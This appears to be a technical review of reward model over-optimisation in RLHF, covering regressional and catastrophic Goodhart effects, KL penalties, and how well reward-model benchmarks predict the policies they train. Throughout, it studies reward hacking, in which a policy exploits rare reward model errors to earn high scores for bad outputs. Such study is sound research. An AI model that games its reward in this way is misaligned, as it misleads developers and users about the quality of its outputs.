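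Their theory treats the ground truth rewards of possible outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of these outputs is relevant to any given prompt. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the gain in ground truth reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

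$K$ imposes a limit because a policy close to its starting point can't concentrate on very rare, very good outputs. $M$ imposes another because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs and give no information about the others. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise this ceiling, and with an imperfect proxy it risks over-optimisation.

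In the experiments, peak ground truth reward rose almost linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this relation explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-N, compared with 57.1% for a relation linear in $M$. A relation linear in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't settle the exact form. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit. If this relation holds, matching the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take more than a billion comparisons.

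Reversing about a third of the labels, with close pairs more likely to be reversed, preserved the trend but made the fit slightly worse. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the sampled outputs to imitate the ideal outcome of training with a KL penalty. They didn't train a policy, so their results support the general claim that the peak rises with better reward models more than they support the reinforcement learning curve.

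Researchers have also fitted that curve to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of ground truth reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a good fit, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about equally well. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit even with the average reward margin during training in place of $d$. The rise and fall therefore seems fairly general, but the evidence for the logarithm in the formula is weaker.

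### Selecting partly for noise

Some loss is unavoidable even if a reward model has no systematic errors. If its score is the ground truth reward plus independent random noise, the outputs with the highest scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have positive noise. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. It resembles the way top scorers on an exam, who were partly lucky, do less well when they retake it.

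If the ground truth reward and the noise are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_{\mathrm G}$ and $\sigma_z$, the expected ground truth reward of an output with proxy score $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\mathrm G}\mid r_{\mathrm{RM}}=c]=s\,c,\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm G}^2}{\sigma_{\mathrm G}^2+\sigma_z^2}.$$

If the noise has half the standard deviation of the ground truth reward, $s$ is 0.8, so an output that scores 3 has a ground truth reward of 2.4 on average.

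Wen and colleagues use this result to link accuracy to over-optimisation. They consider two independently drawn outputs. The difference between their ground truth rewards is normal with variance $2\sigma_{\mathrm G}^2$, and the noise adds an independent error with variance $2\sigma_z^2$. The reward model misorders the pair if the error has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger. Averaging the probability of this over all true differences gives the accuracy $a$ as an integral, which Wen and colleagues evaluate numerically. The integral also has a closed form, which can be solved for $s$:

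$$a=\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{s},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

At 60% accuracy, only 10% of the gain in proxy reward is real. The share rises to half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. These shares are lower than the normalised drop ratios in the previous section because they compare the real gain with the proxy gain, which noise inflates, rather than with the gain from optimising the ground truth.

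Under these assumptions, accuracy completely determines the expected over-optimisation. But the model can't explain a decline in ground truth reward, because $s$ is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected ground truth reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better at every length in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after additional text has stopped helping.

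In Wen and colleagues' experiments, optimising the proxies with best-of-N caused almost no decline in ground truth reward when the ground truth was the reward model trained on clean labels. When the ground truth was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the reward declined noticeably under nearly all proxies. Some pairs of proxy and ground truth from the two cases had similar accuracy, so accuracy alone couldn't have predicted which would lead to a decline. One possible reason is that a model trained on flipped labels ranks the highest-scoring outputs in an idiosyncratic way, which a proxy trained on different labels doesn't match.

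### Why low average error does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the starting policy's outputs and still lead to a very bad policy. For example, it might rank everything correctly except for a group of terrible outputs, which it scores above all others. If the starting policy writes one of these in every 100,000 outputs, at most 0.002% of random pairs contain one, so accuracy is at least 99.998%. But the policy that maximizes the reward model's score writes only these terrible outputs.

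This does more harm as the amount of optimisation increases. Best-of-1,000 would include, and therefore select, a terrible output for about 1% of prompts, compared with 63% for best-of-100,000. In general, best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the starting policy, so the reward model's average error on the selected outputs is at most N times its average error on the starting policy's outputs. If the average error on the starting policy's outputs is 0.001, the upper bound is 0.01 for best-of-10, but 1 for best-of-1,000, which is too high to be much use.

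In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty limits the harm only if it is strong enough. Switching entirely to the terrible outputs requires a KL divergence of 11.5 nats. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective writes terrible outputs at least 18% of the time, and with a weight of 0.05, more than 99.9%. Training may end long before the policy reaches this optimum, since policy gradient raises the probability of rare outputs slowly. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a disaster, though this argument doesn't show that disasters are common. To rule one out, a developer would need to limit both how far the policy moves and how large the reward model's rare errors can be.

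### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

If rare errors can be extremely large, even a tight limit on KL divergence doesn't protect against them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$.

Suppose the policy changes so that it writes outputs scoring above some high value $t$ with probability $1/t$. This alone adds at least about 1 to the average proxy reward, since a score of at least $t$ now occurs $1/t$ of the time. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting policy already wrote such outputs:

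| Threshold $t$ | KL cost, starting probability $t^{-2}$ (heavy tail) | KL cost, starting probability $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy tail, the penalty approaches zero as $t$ increases. With a numerator larger than 1, the policy's average proxy reward could be arbitrarily high, still with almost no penalty. If the ground truth reward is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the policy's ground truth reward ends up no higher than at the start. The policy writes almost the same outputs as before, except for an occasional one with an enormous, undeserved score.

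Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy's ground truth reward grow without limit. The proof assumes that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the ground truth reward, and that the ground truth reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit. They concede that the independence assumption probably does not hold in practice.

The negative result shows that bad policies with high proxy reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. A reward model with bounded scores also prevents the problem. When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although results for the larger model on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences to which the larger model gave unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring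 sequence they found 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The catastrophe therefore looks unlikely for these models, although the researchers tested the scores rather than the errors in them.

Accuracy would be nearly the same whether the reward model's errors had light or heavy tails, because it ignores the size of errors and extreme errors occur in very few pairs.

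### Speed and KL efficiency

Whether a high-variance or an accurate reward model works better can depend on how long training lasts. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, high-variance proxy reward models produced faster gains that levelled off sooner, while accurate ones typically produced larger gains per unit of KL divergence.

The curves above help to explain this pattern if one assumes that higher variance makes $d$ grow faster and higher accuracy lowers $\beta$. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty, so $d$ grows by about the same amount in each step. Suppose that a high-variance reward model with $\beta=0.5$ moves the policy by 0.03 per step, and a more accurate one with $\beta=0.4$ moves it by 0.01. With $\alpha=1$ for both, the ground truth reward develops as follows:

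| Training steps | High-variance model: KL | High-variance model: reward | More accurate model: KL | More accurate model: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 36 | 0.62 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 400 | 144 | −2.91 | 16 | 1.78 |

The high-variance model is ahead for roughly the first 140 steps, so it is the better choice for a 100-step run but not for a 400-step one. The numbers are invented to show how the two findings fit together, so they don't indicate when the lead would change in a real run.

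The reward model needs to be accurate on the policy's own outputs, which is called on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause reward hacking. During a long training run, a developer would have to keep measuring on-policy accuracy as the policy changes, which requires new ground truth labels. Without those labels, a high-variance reward model is the riskier choice, because its proxy reward keeps rising after the ground truth reward has begun to fall.

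## Benchmark scores of published reward models set against the policies they train

Developers often choose a reward model from a public leaderboard, where the candidates differ in size, training data and underlying language model all at once. In controlled experiments, researchers build reward models that differ in a known way. To test whether leaderboard scores are a good basis for choosing, several groups trained policies on reward models with known benchmark scores, then judged the policies using human votes, standard tests or, in one case, another language model.

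### Early evidence from larger reward models

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that better data improved the policy most in preference training, followed by using PPO instead of DPO, then a better reward model, then additional training prompts. To get better reward models, they increased the size from 13 to 70 billion parameters and combined more preference datasets. Scaling up the reward model improved PPO policies by up to 5% on mathematics tests but made little difference in other areas.

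Malik and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward models with different benchmark accuracies can train similarly good policies. The choice of tests may explain part of the result. Preference training adds little factual knowledge, so even a perfect reward model could hardly raise the score on a knowledge test. Mathematics scores can improve more, because a policy that sometimes solves a problem can learn to solve it more reliably.

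### A trial judged by voters

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. They selected nine published reward models, favouring recent ones that did well on RewardBench, and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Users compared the policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models, casting 12,190 votes in six days in September 2024.

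The training method was DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers, and each of the nine reward models scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the training sets differed only in how the reward models ordered the answers. Reward variance therefore can't explain any difference between these policies.

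Frick and colleagues compared the results with two kinds of accuracy. Human preference accuracy is the share of earlier Arena votes that the reward model predicts correctly, excluding ties. The votes come from 16,038 comparisons between 20 language models. Correctness accuracy uses pairs of answers from the same language model, one right and one wrong, to questions from five tests with checkable answers. The two datasets form the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

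| Reward model | Human preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Arena score of the policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
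| None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from. The differences of two to six points are well within the margin of error, so training with these reward models probably made little difference. The top four policies are clearly better than the starting model. On the usual Arena scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the best policy, with a 38-point lead, would win about 55% of votes against the starting model. It came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model.

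Larger reward models did not reliably produce better policies. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and the policy trained with InternLM2-20B-Reward scored lower than the one trained with the 7B version.

Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Human preference accuracy was the best predictor, and Frick and colleagues report a highest correlation of 0.77 for PPE as a whole. They also divided the test pairs into categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, and rated each reward model mainly by its weakest categories, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. That explanation would fit PPO better than this trial, which used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so the policy could not search for new errors during training.

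Some of the other measures had almost no relation to the outcome. One of them tests whether a reward model's average scores over many prompts rank the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on this measure, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the untrained model. This makes sense because training requires the reward model to compare answers from one policy, and knowing which language models are generally better doesn't help with that.

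The accuracies also show that human votes are a noisy ground truth. A simple baseline in PPE that favours longer answers agrees with voters on 59.8% of pairs, more often than three of the nine reward models do. The best result, 68.6%, comes from several large language models voting together as judges. Nearly all the reward models lie in a range of about ten percentage points. OffsetBias, one of the three that did worse than the length baseline, still trained the fourth-best policy.

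ArmoRM matched voters' preferences on only 60.6% of pairs, barely more than the length baseline, and the policy trained with it was not clearly better than the untrained model. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth in most of their experiments, so the policies that gained most by that measure wouldn't necessarily please Arena voters.

### How little nine reward models can settle

The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ between $n$ pairs of values is

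$$\tanh\!\Big(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\Big).$$

For a correlation of $r=0.77$ across $n=9$ reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation could be nearly perfect, or so weak that it is almost useless for choosing a reward model. With 50 reward models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.63 to 0.86.

The small number of reward models limits this comparison, and adding another requires training and testing another policy. More votes would not have helped much. The nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 5, so noise in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between policies.

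The result also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models. The correlation between overall human preference accuracy and Arena score in the table is 0.71 across all nine models, but drops to 0.28 without those two. The Athene models come from a project that shares several researchers with the trial. This can't have biased the votes, since voters didn't know which policy they were judging, but the result would be more convincing if the correlation also held among the other seven models.

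The choice of measure makes the reported correlation somewhat optimistic. Frick and colleagues calculated 49 correlations, one for each of seven measures in each of seven categories of human preference pairs. If all 49 were independent and unrelated to the outcome, at least one would reach 0.77 about 30% of the time. The actual chance is smaller because the combinations overlap a great deal. Accuracy is also the measure most people would have picked in advance. The 0.80 is more doubtful, because they found it by trying different weightings of the categories on the same nine outcomes.

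The trial can't show which kind of accuracy is better, either. Among the tests with checkable answers, mathematics predicted the outcome best. Accuracy on that test alone correlates at 0.75 with the Arena scores, slightly higher than overall human preference accuracy in the same calculation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations with human preference measures fell slightly, while those with correctness measures stayed the same. A little of the correlation between human preference accuracy and the unadjusted scores may therefore come from predicting which style voters like.

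The negative correlation for RewardBench has the same weaknesses. RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 prompts with two answers each and covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It was the first benchmark of its kind, so developers had time to tune their reward models to it. In a possible sign of such tuning, Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and their own RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves. Frick and colleagues selected reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking, where tuning would matter most. Their result is a reason not to choose between leading reward models by small differences in RewardBench score, but it doesn't imply that a low-scoring model would work just as well.

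### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N

Most reward model benchmarks reuse prompts from tests that researchers also use to evaluate finished policies. If a developer has tuned both the reward model and the policy on such prompts, their scores can agree for reasons unrelated to the reward model's quality. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to avoid this problem. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier datasets.

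RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on example answers, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. For each of 113 reward models, the researchers then calculated the test results using only the answer that model scored highest for each prompt. The average result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The formula above gives an interval from 0.82 to 0.91, though it is too narrow to the extent that some of the reward models are variants of one another.

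Scores on the factuality questions in RewardBench 2 correlated most strongly with the best-of-16 results, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted mathematics and coding results particularly well. These patterns are plausible, since a reward model's ability to recognise wrong statements is useful in many kinds of tasks.

Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models as generators, but too many of their 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model selected. They therefore used the weaker Tulu model. The correlation of 0.87 applies when answers differ clearly in quality, and it would probably be lower for a strong policy on easy prompts.

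### Seventeen reward models in PPO

For PPO, the same researchers trained policies on 17 of their own reward models. All policies started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu preference dataset. The reward models differed in starting language model, preference data and training settings. For three of them, the researchers had deliberately flipped labels in the preference data. The PPO column gives the policy's average over nine tests, on which Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of tests, so the two columns have different scales.

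| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 1e-6, 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
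| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 2e-5, 1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 1e-6, 1 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, flipped labels | 3e-6, 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
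| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 3e-6, 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the PPO result is 0.72. This positive correlation comes entirely from three models that were trained on flipped labels and that no developer would use. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, because of reward models that don't match the policy.

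The benchmark does identify very bad reward models. The one that scored 6.1, far below the 25 that random guessing would give on most of the benchmark, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. The one that scored 21.9, close to guessing, left the policy's average where it started. The third scored 42.0 and still improved the policy by about two points, as much as the best of the three reward models based on Llama Instruct did.

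Among the first nine reward models in the table, which match the policy in both starting model and prompts, the benchmark score had no visible effect on the PPO result. The scores range from 49.8 to 68.7, while the PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the second-lowest score produced the highest PPO result. Even these small differences in PPO results may be due to chance, since two of the nine reward models have the same starting model, data and settings, and their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the whole range.

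DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3, and all nine did about as well. Perhaps the policy had already learned what it could from these prompts, so a better reward model could not help. The reporting may also hide differences, because Malik and colleagues give the result of the best checkpoint in each case. A policy that peaked and then declined through over-optimisation could therefore look as good as one that kept improving.

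### A mismatch between reward model and policy

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling. But the policy trained against it with PPO averaged 54.5, hardly better than the untrained policy. All three reward models that started from Llama 8B Instruct did worse in PPO than the nine that started from Tulu models. Changing the KL penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

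Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Even the mismatched models here, Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, both derive from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the later training stages. The researchers didn't run PPO with reward models from unrelated families such as Qwen, because these divide text into tokens differently, which complicates the software.

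The result agrees with the theorem by Razin and colleagues that different policies need different reward models, but the cause of the failure is unclear. The Llama-based reward models could probably rank the initial policy's answers well, at least on the test prompts, because they selected better answers than any other reward models did from best-of-16 candidates generated by the same Tulu model that PPO started from. The failure could come from the sizes of the scores, which best-of-N ignores, or from errors on the new outputs that the policy produced as it changed. Malik and colleagues don't report reward variance or accuracy during training, which might distinguish these explanations.

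The researchers compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models slightly preferred the outputs of the language model they started from. Llama-based reward models ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Tulu and Qwen. In PPO, a Llama-based reward model with this bias might push a Tulu policy towards writing like Llama Instruct, even where this doesn't improve the answer. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

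Reward models can improve policies from a different model family. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models based on Llama and Gemma improved Pythia policies. However, Razin and colleagues measured the improvement with another reward model, while Malik and colleagues used tests of specific skills. The evidence for the lineage effect in PPO also comes from only three reward models with the same starting model.

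The two reward models trained only on Skywork data did better than the Llama-based ones but worse than the first nine. Malik and colleagues attribute the worse result to PPO's use of prompts from the Tulu dataset, which these reward models had not seen. But the Skywork dataset is also smaller (80,000 pairs compared with 270,000), so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

Other benchmarks had the same problem. When the reward models trained on flipped labels are excluded, the correlation with the PPO result is −0.81 for the original RewardBench and −0.29 for PPE's human preference accuracy. That accuracy was the human preference measure that best predicted the Arena scores, but it did not help in choosing between these reward models.

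### RM-Bench and Personalized RewardBench

Two other benchmarks come with claims that they predict policy quality, both from smaller comparisons.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognize a correct answer regardless of its style. For most of the 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer, so a reward model couldn't score well just by preferring a stronger language model's writing. Each answer has a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting. Hard accuracy is how often the reward model prefers the correct answer when the incorrect one has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, at 70.1%, but its hard accuracy was only 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

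Liu and colleagues compared these scores with policy performance, using four reward models and the PPO policies trained on them from the Tulu 2.5 series, which accompanied the work by Ivison and colleagues. The reward models had learned from different preference datasets of equal size. Across mathematics, coding and safety tests, the correlation between score and performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), so a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time if there were no relation. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

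The abstract calls the correlation strong, but the text calls it moderate. The p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, which would be the four reward models counted once in each of the three areas. These points aren't independent, because each reward model supplies three of them. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but accuracy on answers of the same style for coding, because code usually has a uniform format. Choosing a different measure for one area adds flexibility to the analysis of an already small comparison.

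Five of the reward models in the trial by Frick and colleagues also appear in the RM-Bench ranking. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores highest of the five at 70.1%, followed by Nemotron at 69.5%, OffsetBias at 69.0%, InternLM2-20B at 68.3% and InternLM2-7B at 67.1%. Of the five policies trained with these reward models, voters liked the InternLM2-7B one best, while the Skywork one was no better than the untrained model. Five reward models within three percentage points of each other are weak evidence, but these results don't support using RM-Bench to choose between leading candidates.

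*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) measures whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Both answers in a pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's criteria. Ma and colleagues compared six reward models in best-of-16 and PPO, using a policy with half a billion parameters. A larger language model judged the policies' answers by the users' criteria.

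Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. These correlations don't support their conclusion that accuracy on the new benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. A random ordering of six reward models would give a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The new benchmark did better on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking, but these also compare only six reward models.

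Ma and colleagues defend the ranking with confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, which are narrow because each is computed from roughly a thousand test pairs. The intervals show that the accuracies are measured precisely, but not that the relation between accuracy and policy quality would hold for other reward models. Evidence for that depends on the number of reward models compared, not the number of test pairs.

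### How a real relation can look weak

Even if accuracy does matter, several features of these comparisons could hide it. One is a narrow range of scores. Suppose that a benchmark score and policy quality have a correlation of $r$ across all reward models, and that a study includes only reward models whose scores spread $u$ times as widely. If the relation is linear with equal scatter throughout, the expected correlation is

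$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

With $r=0.87$ and $u=\tfrac14$, the correlation drops to 0.40. In a study of nine reward models, a true correlation of 0.40 would come out negative about 15% of the time. A benchmark could therefore be very good at separating strong reward models from weak ones and still show no correlation, or a negative one, in a comparison of the top nine. Adding extremely bad reward models has the opposite effect and raises the correlation, as the 17 PPO runs show.

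Developers can reject a reward model that prefers wrong answers without a benchmark. They usually need to choose among several good candidates with a narrow range of scores, where there is the least evidence that benchmarks help. *R-Align* provides another example, in which two reward models with similar scores produced very different policies.

Benchmark scores can also be less predictive of policy quality when the benchmark's prompts and answers differ from the policy's. In the trial with human voters, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and all the human preference pairs came from Chatbot Arena, where people also judged the policies. The preference pairs and the final votes therefore came from similar users asking similar questions. This favours human preference accuracy over RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources and include answers with artificially introduced errors. The same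 accuracy might predict less for a policy meant for a different use, such as answering medical questions. Personalized RewardBench matches its test to the outcome even more closely, since the final judge is guided by the same user criteria that define the correct answers.

A benchmark's answers can differ from those the policy produces in training, even when the prompts match. PPE's human preference pairs come from 20 language models, which don't include the trial's policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of these models may give answers of very different quality, while 16 answers from one policy are more alike. PPE's correctness pairs are closer to training in this respect because both answers come from the same model, but their right-or-wrong labels leave out much of what voters care about.

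How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the training method. Best-of-N and DPO use only the order of the answers, while PPO also uses the sizes of the scores and has the reward model score new outputs throughout training, so accuracy should predict PPO results least well. Consistent with this, RewardBench 2 found a high correlation for best-of-N and no useful one for PPO among reasonable reward models. The 0.77 for DPO also fits, but its interval is too wide to confirm the pattern. Frick and colleagues caution that their result applies to one starting model and to DPO, and that PPO may require different properties.

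The studies also measure policy quality differently. Arena voters judge whole answers, including their tone and layout, while the tests used by Malik and colleagues mostly check whether an answer is right. If training with a reward model makes a policy explain things more clearly, the policy's Arena score might rise without any change in its test results.

Malik and colleagues recommend using a benchmark to choose a recipe instead of a finished reward model. A developer would find the preference data and settings that produced a high score and use them to train a new reward model, starting from a model in the policy's own lineage. This would avoid the mismatch seen with the Llama-based reward models. It takes more work than downloading the top entry on a leaderboard, and judging from the nine matched reward models, a better recipe may not improve the PPO policy any further once the score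 is moderate.

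## Tests of measures meant to predict the policy better than accuracy

Benchmark accuracy can rule out very bad reward models but does little to separate good ones, so several groups have looked for a measure that better predicts the trained policy's performance. The alternative is to train a policy on every candidate reward model, which takes a lot of compute. One proposal changes which errors count, another also checks the reward model's reasons, and a third keeps accuracy but changes the test set.

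### Leaving out errors that probably do no harm

In theory, a wrong score usually does little harm if it lies below the policy's average score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns this idea into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. The test set $\mathcal{S}$ contains prompts $x$, each with a preferred output $y^+$ and one or more rejected outputs $y_k^-$. For each prompt, one also samples outputs from the initial policy and averages their scores, which gives $\bar V(x)$. The measure is

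$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

Removing $\bar V(x)$ turns this into ordinary accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore never lower than ordinary accuracy on the same test set.

Suppose the policy's outputs to a prompt score 0.4 on average, and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because 0.2 is below 0.4 and training will probably make the rejected answer less likely. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, both measures would count an error. Both would also count an error with the original scores if the policy were weaker and its outputs averaged 0, so the same reward model's harm-aware accuracy can differ between policies.

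Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. In the example, training also makes the preferred answer less likely, which is a loss if that answer was excellent. A preference label can't rule this out, because it shows which answer is better but not how good either is. At the extreme, a reward model that scores the policy's average output above every answer in the test set has a harm-aware accuracy of 100%, however badly it ranks those answers.

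### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four small policies on each of 13 published reward models. They used RLOO for two passes through about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts and averaged three runs for each pair of policy and reward model. ArmoRM served as the ground truth. They measured both kinds of accuracy on 500 of the training prompts, using UltraFeedback's answers with ArmoRM's labels. To estimate $\bar V(x)$, they sampled ten outputs per prompt from the policy. They also measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, again with ArmoRM's labels.

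The paper's rounded results give these Spearman correlations with the gain in ground truth reward:

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

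Harm-aware accuracy was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies and about equally good for the other two. Even its best correlation, 0.4, is weak, and with 13 reward models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.78.

The lack of any change for Qwen3-1.7B-Base is likely because this policy has had no instruction training, so its own outputs probably score lower than most of the test answers. Its average score then rarely exceeds that of a rejected answer, and harm-aware accuracy is at most 0.4 percentage points above ordinary accuracy, compared with 5 to 11 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

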